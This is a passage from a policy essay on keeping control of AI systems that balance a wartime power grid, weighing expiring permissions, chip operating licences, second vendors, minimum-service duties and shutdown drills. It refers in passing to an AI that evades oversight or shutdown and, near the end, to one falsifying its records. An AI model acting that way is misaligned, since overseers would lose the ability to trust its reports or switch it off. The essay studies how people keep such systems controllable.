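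A body outside the wartime government, such as an electricity regulator or a parliamentary committee, would have to accept that evidence. Parliament could also require a larger majority for each successive renewal, as Ackerman proposed for emergency powers.

It would be dangerous for the permission to expire suddenly, because an enemy could plan an attack for the next day. The permission could instead run out in stages. If the AI's share of the balancing work fell by a fifth each week, the engineers would take over gradually and discover any serious problem while the AI was still available.

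Kidron has proposed another kind of permission, which companies would need before releasing certain AI products. They would have to show that a product could not cross any of a list of "red lines", including evading human oversight or shutdown, and Britain's AI Security Institute would have to approve it. Proving that a model could never do something is very hard. A single approval before release would also do little about a fault that first appeared two years later, in wartime.

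*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, proposes building expiry into chips through "operating licenses". A chip would stop working unless someone periodically renewed its key. Perez points out that this reverses the usual default, but that its value depends on who decides whether to renew the key and on what evidence.

The length of the licence creates a trade-off in war. If a regulator refused to renew a 30-day key, the chip would run for another 15 days on average, which is far too long for a dangerous grid fault. With a one-day key, the average would be 12 hours, but an enemy could shut down a working chip by cutting cables so that it lost contact with the issuer for more than a day. A country whose keys came from a foreign manufacturer would also depend on that manufacturer's government.

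Chip licences are therefore better suited to restricting the development of dangerous models than to controlling a grid. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), by Peter Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has that broader aim. It lists what governments would need for a coordinated halt, including tracking advanced chips, monitoring how data centres use them, and protecting model weights. These measures would not train people to balance a grid.

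### Keeping the hospitals supplied

Perez would legally require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an AI interruption. Rules for each sector would set that minimum, such as being able to sort patients by urgency, authorise payments or keep water flowing. Perez finds no such requirement in existing law. American rules for health data, the power grid and banks cover emergency operations and recovery, but none requires an organisation to be able to deliver its service without AI.

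Some invented figures illustrate what the duty could achieve on the wartime grid. Suppose demand is 30 gigawatts, and engineers using older software and wider safety margins can supply 24. If they cut everyone equally, they preserve 80% of the service. But suppose hospitals, water, communications and defence use 8 of the 30 gigawatts, and a gigawatt is worth five times as much to them as to other users. Protecting them and cutting only the others preserves about 90% of the total value:

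(8 × 5 + 16) / (8 × 5 + 22) = 56/62 ≈ 0.90

In the earlier grid model, stopping the AI during the crisis was worthwhile only if the fallback could supply at least 83% of the value. With the same engineers and the same amount of electricity, a priority list would meet that threshold but equal cuts would not. Everyone not on the list would be without power for about six and a half hours a day, if they took turns.

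Someone has to decide who is on that list, and the army will want its factories included. Parliament could settle the principles in peacetime, when a minister is under less pressure to put arms production ahead of home heating. The operator would need to check that it could cut off a district without cutting off the hospital there. Perez proposes that the supervising authority keep a similar plan for itself, so that it could still work without the systems it might order others to stop.

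Perez also suggests requiring a delay before an AI's most serious decisions take effect, so that a person can intervene. A delay wouldn't work for instructions that balance the grid every few seconds, but it could work for slower decisions, such as closing a power station for repairs or selling reserve fuel, whose effects would remain after the AI was shut down. Technical containment, such as restricting the AI's network access, could also limit the damage while officials decide whether to shut the AI down.

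A second vendor is cheaper protection than a full manual fallback. Its model could receive the same data as the first vendor's without controlling anything, and engineers could compare the two every day. A fault that appeared in only one model would be much easier to deal with. But two American models could share a weakness, and a foreign grid could lose access to both if the US government restricted exports, as it did in June 2026.

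ITPro reports an argument that Britain must reduce its reliance on foreign technology as well as gain emergency powers. In June, MPs voted 255 to 77 against requiring the government to publish a strategy on that reliance, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). A domestic vendor would protect the grid against a foreign cut-off, but it would not necessarily make a better model, and the country's own wartime government could put more pressure on the vendor.

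All of these measures depend on rehearsal. RAND's preparedness work, by Somani and colleagues, treats a loss of control as an emergency that governments and developers must be ready to detect, escalate and contain. With an agreed route for raising the alarm, the grid's engineers would know whom to call that night. Perez found that the interruption plans in existing instruments were mostly companies' plans for their own systems, and cites *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), by Isaak Mengesha and colleagues, on the lack of equivalent government plans.

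In capability-based planning, a method from defence, planners prepare for tasks that many different crises would require instead of trying to predict one crisis. For a grid, such tasks could include disconnecting an AI within a minute, running for a week without it, and telling the public whose power will go off and when. The same preparation would be useful after a software failure, a cyberattack or a foreign government's export order, so the value of the spending would not depend on guessing correctly how AI will go wrong.

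### Will a wartime government waive any rule?

A government that thinks a faulty AI is helping it win a war will probably try to keep using it, whatever the law requires. The renewed coal-plant orders and the Pentagon's exemption process are good reasons to take this objection seriously. It weakens some proposals more than others.

| Arrangement | How a wartime government could avoid it | What would remain |
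|---|---|---|
| American stop order | Decline to issue it | The developer's technical ability to stop |
| British last-resort power | Never make the regulations, or decline to use them | Any equipment and exercises already required |
| Expiring permission | Renew it, or change the law | Published evidence behind each renewal |
| Chip licence | Order a domestic issuer to keep renewing the key | The ability to withhold later keys |
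| Second vendor | Stop paying for it | A tested alternative, for a time |
| Minimum-service duty | Cancel drills and reassign engineers | Equipment, written plans and recent skills |

The objection largely holds for stop orders that only the wartime executive can issue. These powers could still be useful early in a war, or when a fault alarmed the government, but they can't force a reluctant government to act. Moving the decision to a regulator or parliament would help, although a government with a parliamentary majority could take that power back.

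The objection is much weaker against a working fallback. A minister can suspend the legal duty in an afternoon, but the engineers will still know how to run the grid without the AI, probably for some months. If their skill means that disconnecting the AI would lead to planned power cuts rather than a collapse, even a government that cares only about winning the war may prefer to disconnect it after learning that the AI is falsifying its records.

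Sometimes a waiver would be right. If the AI had broken a minor limit once and the engineers could supply only a third of the country's electricity without it, switching it off might kill far more people than leaving it on. The law could allow such waivers but require whoever signs one to publish estimates of the harm from switching the AI off and from leaving it on, along with a date by which the fallback will be ready. In wartime, some of these details might have to go to a closed parliamentary committee instead, so that the enemy doesn't learn where the grid is weak.

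Peacetime neglect may threaten a minimum-service duty more than a wartime waiver would. Drills cost money, the AI works well on most days, and an operator can cancel one exercise after another without anyone announcing a change of policy. A regulator could make this harder by running the drills itself, without notice, and publishing how much of the service each operator maintained.
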